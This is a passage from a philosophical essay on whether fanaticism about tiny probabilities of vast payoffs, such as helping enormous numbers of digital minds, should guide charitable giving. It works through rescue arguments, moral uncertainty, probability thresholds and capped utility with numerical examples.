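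However, the conclusion is about how much things matter, and a donor also needs to know how much a donation can change. The Sun matters far more to humanity than any one clinic, but a donation can help only the clinic. Some supporters go further and suggest that a dollar spent on AI welfare might do as much good, in expectation, as sparing millions of digital minds from torture. If 10^58 minds are at stake, a 10^-52 chance of sparing them all would be enough. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would ignore this one. A donor could avoid such odds by trying to help a smaller population that is easier to influence, but the numbers that made digital minds seem overwhelmingly important would then no longer apply.

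So someone who rejects fanaticism can accept that digital minds are most of what matters, but will find it harder to accept that their next donation should go to digital minds. Some defenders of fanaticism would say that this concedes too much, because they think longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority, follows even for people who reject fanaticism.

Anyone who accepts both conclusions also has to reconcile them. Some defenders say that a fanatic should try above all to raise the chance of infinite value. On that view, a finite population of digital minds is valuable mainly because it might raise that chance, which is an odd result for someone who began by claiming that these minds are most of what matters.

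### Kowalczyk's island rescue

Kowalczyk defends fanaticism only for rescues. On this view, however many people we could save for certain, any nonzero chance of saving a larger number is better if that number is large enough.

The argument starts with a case in which a volcano threatens two islands. You captain the only rescue boat nearby and can head for just one island. You are certain to reach the small island, where there is one person. There are four people on the large island, but the sea around it is calm enough to cross only one time in three.

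| | Head for the small island | Head for the large island |
|---|---|---|
| Calm sea (probability 1/3) | 1 saved | 4 saved |
| Stormy sea (probability 2/3) | 1 saved | 0 saved |
| Each person's chance of rescue, if you don't know who is where | 3/15 | 4/15 |

The last row describes a second version of the case. You have a list of all five people but have lost the address book, so each of them is equally likely to be the one on the small island. The argument then has four steps:

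1. In this version, heading for the large island gives every one of the five a better chance of survival. It is therefore the better option, by what Kowalczyk calls the Greater-Chance Principle.
2. It doesn't matter who is saved, only how many. Saving one person is as good as saving any other.
3. Whatever the sea does, each option saves the same number of people in both versions. Each option is therefore equally good in both versions.
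4. By transitivity, heading for the large island is also better in the original version, where you know who lives where.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of rescue is n/(n + m) if you head for the small island and pm/(n + m) if you head for the large one. The large island is better whenever pm is greater than n, which is true for any p above zero if m is large enough.

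Expected value theory uses this same rate, so in rescue cases Kowalczyk's premises determine how large the prize has to be. The more cautious fanatics, who square probabilities or take logarithms of the number of lives, would go to the small island even if it held one person and the large island held four. Squaring gives the large island a value of 4 × 1/9, or about 0.44 lives, against 1 for the small island. Taking logarithms gives the large island ln(5)/3, or about 0.54, against ln(2), or about 0.69. Both kinds of fanatic would therefore have to either say that it is worse to give all five people a better chance of living or reject one of the other premises.

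One strength of the argument is that nobody in the second version has to trade the size of a benefit against its probability. Each person has a 4/15 chance of survival instead of 3/15. Even people who think individuals may ignore tiny probabilities of enormous benefits usually agree that a higher chance of the same benefit is better.

### Does the argument cover digital minds?

Kowalczyk does not discuss digital minds, so we have to work out which cases fit the argument. In a rescue, everyone affected will either live or die, and death is equally bad and life equally good for each of them. Suppose that 2 billion digital minds already exist and someone is about to delete them all. We can either take a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the deletion or save 1,000 people from malaria for certain. If deletion is as bad for each digital mind as death is for a human, this is a rescue, and trying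 to stop the deletion is better because it saves 2,000 in expectation. The argument assumes that these losses are equal, so someone who thinks deletion is less bad than a human death can accept every premise and still save the humans.

Doubt about whether digital minds are conscious makes the fit less exact. If they might not be moral patients, the large island may have nobody on it. The Greater-Chance Principle covers people who will live or die, but not things that may not be people. A natural extension would cover possible people, as long as our choice does not affect their chance of existing. Kowalczyk describes a case with this structure in a footnote and finds the corresponding judgement plausible. With the extension, a 1% chance that the digital minds are moral patients only divides the expected number of rescues by 100.

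A bigger difficulty is that our choices usually affect who will exist. A donation that changes how companies build AI systems also changes which systems they build. If the donation succeeds, the digital minds of the far future may have good lives, but they will not be the minds that would have had bad lives without it, so no particular mind has a better chance of rescue. To cover this case, the defender needs a further principle that it doesn't matter whether the minds that live well are the ones that would otherwise have lived badly. Many people would accept this principle, but it goes beyond the island case.

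The argument does not cover the creation of new digital minds, because a mind that we never create does not die. Someone can be a complete fanatic about rescues and still think that even a guarantee of creating 10^58 happy digital lives gives us no reason to let anyone die of malaria. The argument therefore does not apply to Dyson's Wager, where the prize consists of new lives. It also does not apply to much of the value in Kowalczyk's own opening example, Bostrom's suggestion that reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percent might be 100 times as important as saving a million lives, because most of those at stake in an extinction are people who would never be born.

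This matters because the enormous estimates are of minds that do not exist yet. The argument works best for digital minds that are already running or will run whatever we do, and there may be too few of those to outweigh present human needs at very low probabilities.

Accepting the argument does not require totalism either. Kowalczyk describes a view that gives absolute priority to the worst off. When the same people will exist whatever we do, the better option on this view is the one whose lowest possible level of welfare is higher. If the options tie, the better one is the one with fewer people expected at that level, and if they tie again, the comparison moves to the next-lowest level. Kowalczyk uses the view only to show what is compatible with the argument. But if digital minds could suffer more than any human can, the view implies that any reduction in the expected number of them at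 the worst level takes priority over every human need. A person could therefore reject totalism and give no weight to creating happy digital minds, yet still have to base almost every choice on digital suffering.

### Trouble with infinitely many people

The premises of the rescue argument contradict one another when there are infinitely many possible people. Kowalczyk shows this with an endless row of people in danger and two ways of helping them:

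| Probability | First way saves | Second way saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | The first person | The second person |
| 2/9 | The first 2 | The next 2 |
| 4/27 | The first 4 | The next 4 |
| 8/81 | The first 8 | The next 8 |

The table continues in the same way forever. The first way gives everyone a better chance of rescue. The person at the front is certain to survive instead of certain to die, and everyone else is twice as likely to survive. The first way is therefore better according to the Greater-Chance Principle. But the two ways save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who is saved.

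A donor who thinks about digital minds cannot easily ignore this problem. Kowalczyk notes that it arises even if the population is certain to be finite, as long as infinitely many possible people have some chance of existing. Anyone who is not completely sure of an upper limit on the number of digital minds may therefore face it.

Kowalczyk replies that our concept of "better" may be indeterminate in such cases. Galileo noticed a similar puzzle about numbers. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, because only some whole numbers are squares, but we can also pair each whole number with its square and have none left over. Both ways of comparing sizes work for finite collections, and there may be no fact about which one captures what we originally meant by "fewer". Likewise, there may be several equally good ways to extend "better" to infinite populations. They would keep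 different premises, but fanaticism about finite rescues would be true on all of them. This would save the argument for the islands, but it gives little guidance to someone choosing between two projects that the extensions rank differently.

### When reluctance is reasonable

Kowalczyk expects many readers to remain uneasy about fanatical conclusions and thinks they are often right to be. A reliable expert might tell you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is then 1.25, slightly more than the one life you could save for certain. But even reliable experts have a margin of error. If the expert's probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You should then be quite unsure whether the donation is better than saving one person, even if you are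 sure that fanaticism is true.

Being unsure which option is better is not by itself a reason to choose the safe one. If every figure between 0.25 and 2.25 is equally likely, the average is 1.25, so an expected value maximizer will still make the donation. Kowalczyk's claim is about whether to believe fanaticism. Our unease about a particular long shot may accurately reflect how badly we estimate tiny probabilities, and if so, it is not strong evidence against fanaticism.

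How far this helps with digital minds depends on the kind of error. If the donor's estimate of a 10^-20 chance of improving 10^58 digital lives is a million times too high, the donation still improves 10^32 lives in expectation, and it is clear which option has the higher expected value. But if the work might backfire, an error of 10^-18 in the net chance of helping could turn the gain into an expected loss of about 10^40 lives, so the donor has good reason to be unsure which option is better.

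The rescue argument also requires some confidence about probabilities. Kowalczyk says it works for people with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, provided the whole range stays above some fixed number greater than zero. A donor who thinks the chance of helping digital minds might be arbitrarily close to zero cannot use the argument to show that helping them is better.

### Tarsney and the case for the far future

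Tarsney recommends permissivism and does not defend fanaticism. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) goes further and argues that rationality rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

Tarsney's earlier paper mentions digital minds only as part of an example from Bostrom, who estimated that an interstellar civilization could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. Bostrom reasoned that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (That is 10^20 lives, but the correct result is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30.) Tarsney expects this reasoning to strike people as fanatical, just as hypothetical gambles do.

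Bostrom's calculation is about ensuring that the digital civilization comes to exist, not about how to treat the minds in it or whether today's AI systems deserve any concern. Tarsney cites Greaves and William MacAskill, among others, for the broader point that risk-neutral expected value maximizers have a very strong case for focusing on the long-term future instead of more certain present benefits. That point doesn't address those questions either. It is a conditional claim about one decision rule, and a project to prevent pandemics could satisfy it as well as a project on AI welfare.

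### Digital minds as a counterexample

A critic may argue that if fanaticism implies we should let people die of malaria for a minute chance of helping digital minds, and doing so would be plainly wrong, then perhaps we should reject fanaticism. Wilkinson reports that Nick Beckstead and Amanda Askell have reasoned similarly, both treating even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject moral theories that imply it.

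Fanaticism leads to the conclusion that we should prioritize speculative digital minds only when combined with four other premises, about the value of digital lives, their number, rival projects, and the step from "better" to "ought". If the conclusion is false, at least one of the five premises is false, but it need not be fanaticism.

How much the critic should blame fanaticism depends on how plausible the other four premises are. Suppose the critic starts out giving fanaticism a 50% chance of being true and, independently, gives the other four premises a 10% chance of all being true. All five then have a 5% chance of being true together. If the critic becomes certain that the five are not all true, the probability of fanaticism falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. If the critic had instead given the other four a 90% chance, the probability of fanaticism would fall to 0.05/0.55, or about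 9%. Someone with serious doubts about totalism or digital consciousness therefore learns very little about fanaticism from the example.

We can also try to find the source of the objection by changing one feature of the case at a time. In each of these choices, the alternative is to save 1,000 people for certain:

| Alternative to saving 1,000 people | Feature removed from the original case |
|---|---|
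| A 10^-20 chance of creating 10^58 good digital lives | None |
| Creating 10^58 good digital lives for certain | The tiny probability |
| A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^58 digital minds that already exist | The creation of new minds |
| A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^58 humans who already exist | The creation of new minds, and their being digital |

Many people would save the 1,000 even if the digital lives were certain. They object to sacrificing existing people to create new ones, or to counting digital lives equally with human ones, and neither objection depends on risk. Others might take the gamble if it could save existing humans but refuse it if it could only create digital minds, so they don't object to tiny probabilities as such. To use the example against fanaticism in particular, a critic should be willing to choose the digital lives when they are certain and unwilling to gamble to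 save existing humans.

Even this critic's objection applies best to expected value theory, because a fanatic may deny that 10^58 lives are enough. To refute fanaticism itself, the critic has to claim that no number of lives would be enough, and then it hardly matters whether the lives are digital.

### Can we trust the intuition?

Wilkinson would reply that our intuitions about such cases deserve little weight. Besides the studies of insurance and fingerprint evidence, Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People also commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads several times, and the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together more likely than one of them alone.

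We also judge large numbers poorly. In a well-known survey, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. If our concern barely changes when the number rises a hundredfold, we will not feel the difference between 10^20 digital minds and 10^58.

The best answer is that ignoring a 1% risk is a different kind of mistake from ignoring a 10^-20 chance. Ignoring 1% risks predictably makes our lives worse, and we can show people why it is foolish. Out of every hundred patients who have an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm, about one will suffer it, and people who picture this tend to change their minds. We can't show them anything similar for a gamble with odds of 10^-20. If all 8 billion people on Earth took one such gamble each, and the gambles were independent, the chance that even one would succeed would be less than one in 10 billion, so a species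 that ignored such chances would almost certainly never notice any difference.

The critic can fairly object that Wilkinson's point about countless agents corrects our intuitions much less than a ward full of patients does. The world plausibly contains infinitely many such agents, but we would have to imagine successes in places we will never observe.

The research on bias also poses a problem for the fanatic. If we distrust our intuitions about small probabilities, we should distrust our estimates of them as well as our unease about fanaticism. As Wilkinson mentions, people greatly overestimate the probability of some events because examples come easily to mind. Stories about conscious computers are vivid and familiar, so a donor who puts the chance of helping a vast digital population at 10^-20 may be making this mistake. No psychologist has tested whether people can tell a 10^-20 chance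 from a 10^-40 one.

Barrett offers a broader defence of the commonsense view, which he calls moderation. Some theories that work well in ordinary contexts break down at the extremes, as classical mechanics does for very small masses or very high speeds. Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism cause trouble only for less plausible versions of moderation, while others raise difficulties that fanatics face too. If he is right, there is little reason to give up moderation. A critic of fanaticism needs to show only that the case against our intuitions about tiny probabilities is no stronger than the case against the principles that lead to fanaticism, not that those intuitions are especially reliable.

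Kowalczyk treats our unease as a reasonable response to uncertain estimates, which makes it weaker evidence against fanaticism. We can test that account with Dyson's Wager, where the odds are stipulated and so cannot be misestimated. The verdict still conflicts with Wilkinson's own intuition, so bad estimates cannot fully explain that reaction. The critic can treat what remains as evidence against fanaticism, but it comes from an imaginary case with exact odds, and a real donor's reluctance to fund work on digital minds adds little to it.

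## Whether rejecting fanaticism avoids the conclusion

Rejecting fanaticism because of what it implies about digital minds may not avoid that implication. A person who thinks fanaticism is probably false may still have to act as if it were true. Some theories that could replace it also imply that digital minds should take priority, at least with the probabilities and numbers a donor might use.

### Being unsure whether fanaticism is true

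Nobody can be certain which theory of value is right, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that this uncertainty can be enough to make a person's preferences fanatical. They make three assumptions:

- Each theory that the person gives some credence ranks prospects by expected utility, using its own utility function.
- The person's own preferences also rank prospects by expected utility.
- If all of those theories rank one prospect at least as high as another, the person likes it at least as much. If one of them also ranks it strictly higher, the person prefers it. This is the Pareto assumption.

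The economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining the preferences of different people applies equally well to combining theories. It implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero. If one function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, unless another theory's function assigns the same payoff limitless negative value that cancels it out. An expected utility maximizer whose utility has no upper limit is a fanatic.

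Suppose a donor takes two theories seriously. On the capped theory, the utility of good lives never exceeds 100. On the linear theory, every life adds 1. The capped theory has a weight of almost 1, and the linear theory has a weight of 10^-6.

1. Saving 1,000 lives for certain has a combined utility of at most 100.001, of which the linear theory contributes 0.001.
2. A 10^-20 chance of x lives gets 10^-20 × 10^-6 × x, or 10^-26 × x, from the linear theory alone.
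3. The gamble is therefore better once x is slightly more than 10^28.

With 10^58 digital lives at stake, the gamble scores 10^32 and the bednets score about 100. The bednets would score higher only if the linear theory had a weight below about 10^-36.

Harsanyi's theorem requires only that the weights be positive, however small. A donor could give the linear theory a weight of 10^-40 and keep buying bednets, much as a fanatic can demand more lives than the universe can hold before accepting a gamble. To get from credences to weights, we need a common scale for comparing what is at stake on different theories. The best-known proposal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, assumes such a scale. We multiply the strength of each theory's reasons for an option by our credence in the theory, then add up the results. If we follow this proposal, a one-in-a-million credence in the linear theory is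 far more than enough to turn the donor away from bednets.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that every moral theory has an "amplification", a second theory with the same verdicts and explanations but much higher stakes. We can't rule out all of these amplifications, because they fit our moral judgements exactly as well as the originals.

However, some high-stakes theories favour people in need now. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can either rescue a person lying in a burning room or break into a closed room where four people live, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The designers give utilitarianism a credence of 99% and a duty-based theory a credence of 1%:

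| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Duty-based theory (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Person in plain sight | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The duty-based theory favours helping the person in plain sight. Similarly, a donor may have some credence in an absolute duty to help people already in danger. If this duty outweighs any finite number of future lives, maximizing expected choiceworthiness could favour the bednets. Moral uncertainty therefore makes the donor fanatical, but not necessarily about digital minds.

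### Escaping the argument from uncertainty

One way to avoid the conclusion is to act on the theory you find most probable and ignore the others. Gustafsson and Torpman defend this view, which they call My Favourite Theory. A donor whose favourite is the capped theory can then ignore the linear theory. But if the favourite theory ranks two options equally, the donor has no reason to choose the one that every other theory ranks higher, so this view violates the Pareto assumption. It also doesn't help a donor whose favourite is totalism. A donor with a credence of 40% in totalism and 20% in each of three capped theories would have to follow totalism despite thinking it probably false.

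Normative externalists such as Brian Weatherson might deny that any interesting rules govern how preferences should reflect uncertainty about value. On this view, if a timid theory is true, a donor who follows it makes no further mistake by disregarding fanaticism. This blocks the argument, but it doesn't much help a donor who doesn't know which theory is true.

A third way to avoid the conclusion is to combine the theories by a rule that extreme values can't dominate. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be on their definition, and that a rule called Highest Median is not fanatical at all. Highest Median orders the theories' ratings of each option from lowest to highest, scores the option by the rating at which half the total credence has accumulated, and chooses the option with the highest score. The robot's options then score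 −1 and −2, so it goes to the closed room. The drawback is that a theory with 49% credence can't change the result when its only rival has 51%, even if the choice is a matter of life and death only on the less likely theory.

Baker considers a compromise that keeps the averaging but limits how much any theory can contribute. If a theory gives an option a rating of x, the rule counts it as 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small ratings and never exceeds 100. Suppose a moderate theory with 99.999% credence rates two options 10 and 5, while a fanatical theory with 0.001% credence rates them 5 and 1,000,000. The second option wins about 15 to 10 without the limit, but the first wins 9.97 to 5 once the limit is applied.

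The limit also erases differences in stakes that should matter. If a theory with 49% credence puts the stakes at 100,000 and its rival with 51% puts them at 10,000, both figures are reduced to 100, and the rival wins because of its slightly higher credence. Baker's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to apply the limit. The stakes look enormous without it and small with it, so the same fanatical reasoning may apply to the choice of whether to use it. A donor could prevent this by adopting externalism about decision rules, but then might as well have adopted externalism about moral theories from the start.

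### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct way to reject fanaticism is to ignore very small chances. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended it. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities, because expected utility maximizers will sometimes end up, needlessly and with high probability, poor and close to death. Philosophers generally set the threshold for ignoring a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion.

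Whether such a threshold allows a donor to ignore digital minds depends on which probability has to pass it. The donor who put the chance of helping 10^58 digital minds at 10^-20 would get these results:

| Possibility | Donor's probability | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 1 in 10 quadrillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds would be moral patients | 10^-2 | Yes | Yes |
| They would be, and 10^58 of them will exist | 10^-5 | No | Yes |
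| Both are true, and the donation improves their lives | 10^-20 | No | No |

Sebo and Long (2023), in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, argue that we should give some moral consideration to any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030. They think the right threshold is much lower, but use this one so that nobody can accuse them of making their conclusion too easy to reach.

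To show how sceptical one has to be to avoid that conclusion, Sebo and Long list a dozen conditions that theorists have proposed for consciousness and estimate how likely each is to be both necessary and missing. For illustration, they assume that a biological material or function is very likely necessary and certainly missing, and that most of the other conditions are probably necessary and probably missing. They also allow for an unknown obstacle. The chance of a conscious AI system by 2030 still comes out at about 0.1%. The calculation treats the conditions as independent, which they admit is very likely wrong, though they doubt that this biases the result against scepticism overall.

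Sebo and Long answer the worry that their argument is another Pascal's wager by arguing that a one-in-a-thousand risk is an ordinary one. We think drunk driving is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone. They contrast such risks with a one-in-a-quintillion chance that a particle collider will create a black hole, and their argument doesn't depend on whether we should care about risks that small. Long and colleagues consider a sceptic who gives a 25% chance to each of three claims: that sentience is enough for moral patienthood, that certain computations are enough for sentience, and that AI systems will soon perform them. The chance that all three are true is still about 2%, which is too high to dismiss.

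But a being can deserve moral consideration without deserving priority, as an example from Sebo and Long shows. Suppose a being has a 1 in 40 chance of mattering morally, and an act has a 1 in 40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the act harms a moral patient is 1 in 1,600, so someone who ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 may disregard that effect after checking how likely it is. A company that runs a possibly distressing test on its own AI system may not be able to disregard the harm, because the test could well hurt the system if it can suffer. A donor can disregard a donation's effect on 10^58 minds in the far future, because the donation is so unlikely to help them.

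Even a threshold for consideration can be hard to apply. Jonathan Birch gives no number, preferring to ask whether a chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that if we can't tell which side of the threshold an AI system falls on, we can't confidently apply the precautionary principle to it.

### What counts as a small probability

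A rule that ignores unlikely outcomes also needs a way to decide what counts as a single outcome. The chance that exactly 8,000,000,000,001 digital minds will exist is tiny, and so is the chance of any other exact number. If we ignored each of these possibilities, we would ignore digital minds even if we were certain that billions of them would exist. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable states cannot avoid this dependence on how we divide up the possibilities.

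Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids the problem, called tail discounting. It sets aside the best and worst parts of the range of outcomes, up to the threshold probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. This can make a great difference to the donor. Suppose there is already a 10% chance that 10^58 digital minds will live well, and a donation would raise it by 10^-20. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the two kinds of rule disagree:

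- **Ignoring unlikely states of the world.** The donation changes the outcome only in states with a total probability of 10^-20, so the donor ignores its effect and buys the bednets.
- **Ignoring the tails.** Removing the best ten-thousandth of the possibilities still leaves a 9.99% chance of a flourishing digital population. The donation adds 10^-20 to that chance, which is worth about 10^38 lives, so the donor funds the research.

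A donor can therefore ignore small probabilities, reject fanaticism and still conclude that digital minds should take priority. Tail discounting blocks this conclusion only if a flourishing digital population is too unlikely to count.

Tail discounting also permits gambles that look almost as fanatical as the ones it rules out. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no upper limit, a 0.000011 chance of enough lives is still better than a guarantee of any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold excludes all the objectionable long shots without also excluding acceptable ones.

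Treating small probabilities as zero is worse when the possible outcome is terrible. Baker cites Yoaav Isaacs's objection that, under this rule, a lottery with a near-certain penny and a tiny chance of doom counts as a free penny. Someone who followed the rule would accept a penny in exchange for a 10^-20 risk of misery for 10^58 digital minds.

Another difficulty is that many negligible chances can add up to one that isn't negligible. Suppose a million people could each make a donation with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a digital catastrophe. Together they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, but if each person ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 when considering their own donation, nobody gives. Kosonen calls such cases Each-We Dilemmas and considers letting individuals count the difference that everyone makes together.

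*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses similar reasoning about seatbelts. Wearing one makes sense as part of reducing our overall risk, but this doesn't show that we should make arbitrary sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. Counting everyone's contributions also wouldn't do much for a donor whose chance of success is 10^-20, since even 8 billion such chances add up to almost nothing.

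### Capping utility

A limit on utility rules out fanaticism, but the limit may be too far away to affect the donor's choice. To see this, let the utility of x good lives be

100 × x / (x + h).

Utility approaches 100 as the number of lives grows, and h is the number of lives that takes it halfway there. The table shows how likely 10^58 digital lives would have to be to outweigh saving 1,000 people for certain, if no other lives count.

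| Halfway point, h | Chance needed | Choice when the chance is 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 1/2 | Bednets |
| 10^12 lives | 10^-9 | Bednets |
| 10^30 lives | 10^-27 | Research on digital minds |

None of these donors is a fanatic, but the last one still funds the research. Since fanatics can also have utility functions that favour the bednets, we can't infer someone's choice from whether they are a fanatic. This kind of function favours the bednets at a chance of 10^-20 only if h is below about 10^23.

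A cap can also favor long shots. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, people live in a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. The second policy can be better, even though it will almost certainly help nobody, because a good past would have brought the world close to the cap and left little value for the first policy to add.

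Digital minds could put us in the same position. Suppose the donor with h at 10^12 now counts every life that will ever exist, and is almost certain that there will be 10^30 good ones, nearly all digital, whatever we do. There is a 10^-20 chance that there will be only 10^11. The donor can either save a billion lives if there are 10^30 or save 1,000 if there are only 10^11. Saving the billion adds about 10^-37 to expected utility, while the remote chance of saving the 1,000 adds about 8 × 10^-28, roughly 8 billion times as much. The donor has avoided fanaticism but still chooses on the basis of a 10^-20 chance, this time that the digital minds will never exist.

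Capping the total can also be bad for the digital minds themselves. Kosonen shows that adding up everyone's well-being and then limiting the utility of the total sometimes requires us to choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose we can give each of a billion digital minds ten happy days for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of giving them all 21 happy days or none. If each mind's prospects are measured by its expected number of happy days, the gamble is better for all of them, by 10.5 to 10. But with a halfway point of 10 billion happy days in total, capping favors the certain option, which has a utility of 50, over the gamble, which has an expected utility of about 34.

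### Setting decision theory aside

The remaining proposal is to stop applying a formal theory when the numbers become too large. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, calls this a fourth option that Beckstead and Thomas overlooked. If everything in the observable universe is worth 10^100 units of utility, standard theory recommends pressing a button that will almost certainly destroy it all, if the button also has a 10^-23 chance of producing more than 10^123 units. Schwitzgebel thinks we can refuse without being irrational. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and he suggests that a decision theory may likewise work well within limits. He thinks we may disregard its results when probabilities fall below some vague threshold, which we can't specify exactly.

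A reader, Richard Chappell, objects that the trilemma also applies to informal ways of choosing. Anyone who is disposed to accept or refuse each of the devil's trades will be reckless, timid or intransitive. If nothing is reasonable in such cases, Chappell thinks we should blame normativity instead of formal models. Schwitzgebel replies that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. There might be a best choice if the devil ever appeared, but we needn't claim to know now what it would be.

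This reply works fairly well for a person with $2,000 and one decision to make, who can buy bednets, call the 10^-20 chance too remote to reason about, and put off deciding about the devil's trades. It works less well for a foundation that must compare hundreds of projects with chances of success ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10^20. The foundation needs a policy, and one that covers enough cases will be timid, reckless or intransitive, which is the choice Schwitzgebel hoped to leave open. The vague limit also gives the foundation no answer for chances in the middle of the range, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of helping a trillion digital minds.

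In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) suggests keeping expected value theory and adding exceptions for cases like Pascal's mugging. Birnbaum compares this to fitting a curve to data, where a slightly more complicated line may be better if it passes much closer to some important points. Simplicity is a virtue in a theory, but Birnbaum argues it doesn't have infinite weight. One reader replied that without a formal statement or worked examples, it was hard to see what the proposal would change in practice.

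Birnbaum doesn't expect rejecting fanaticism to change much about charitable giving, because we act on low probabilities all the time and a wager's chance of succeeding probably has to be far lower before it deserves an exception. In a footnote, Birnbaum allows that this might be different for someone whose priorities depend on huge numbers of digital nematodes in the very far future, if their efforts had a 49% chance of doing as much harm as they would otherwise do good.
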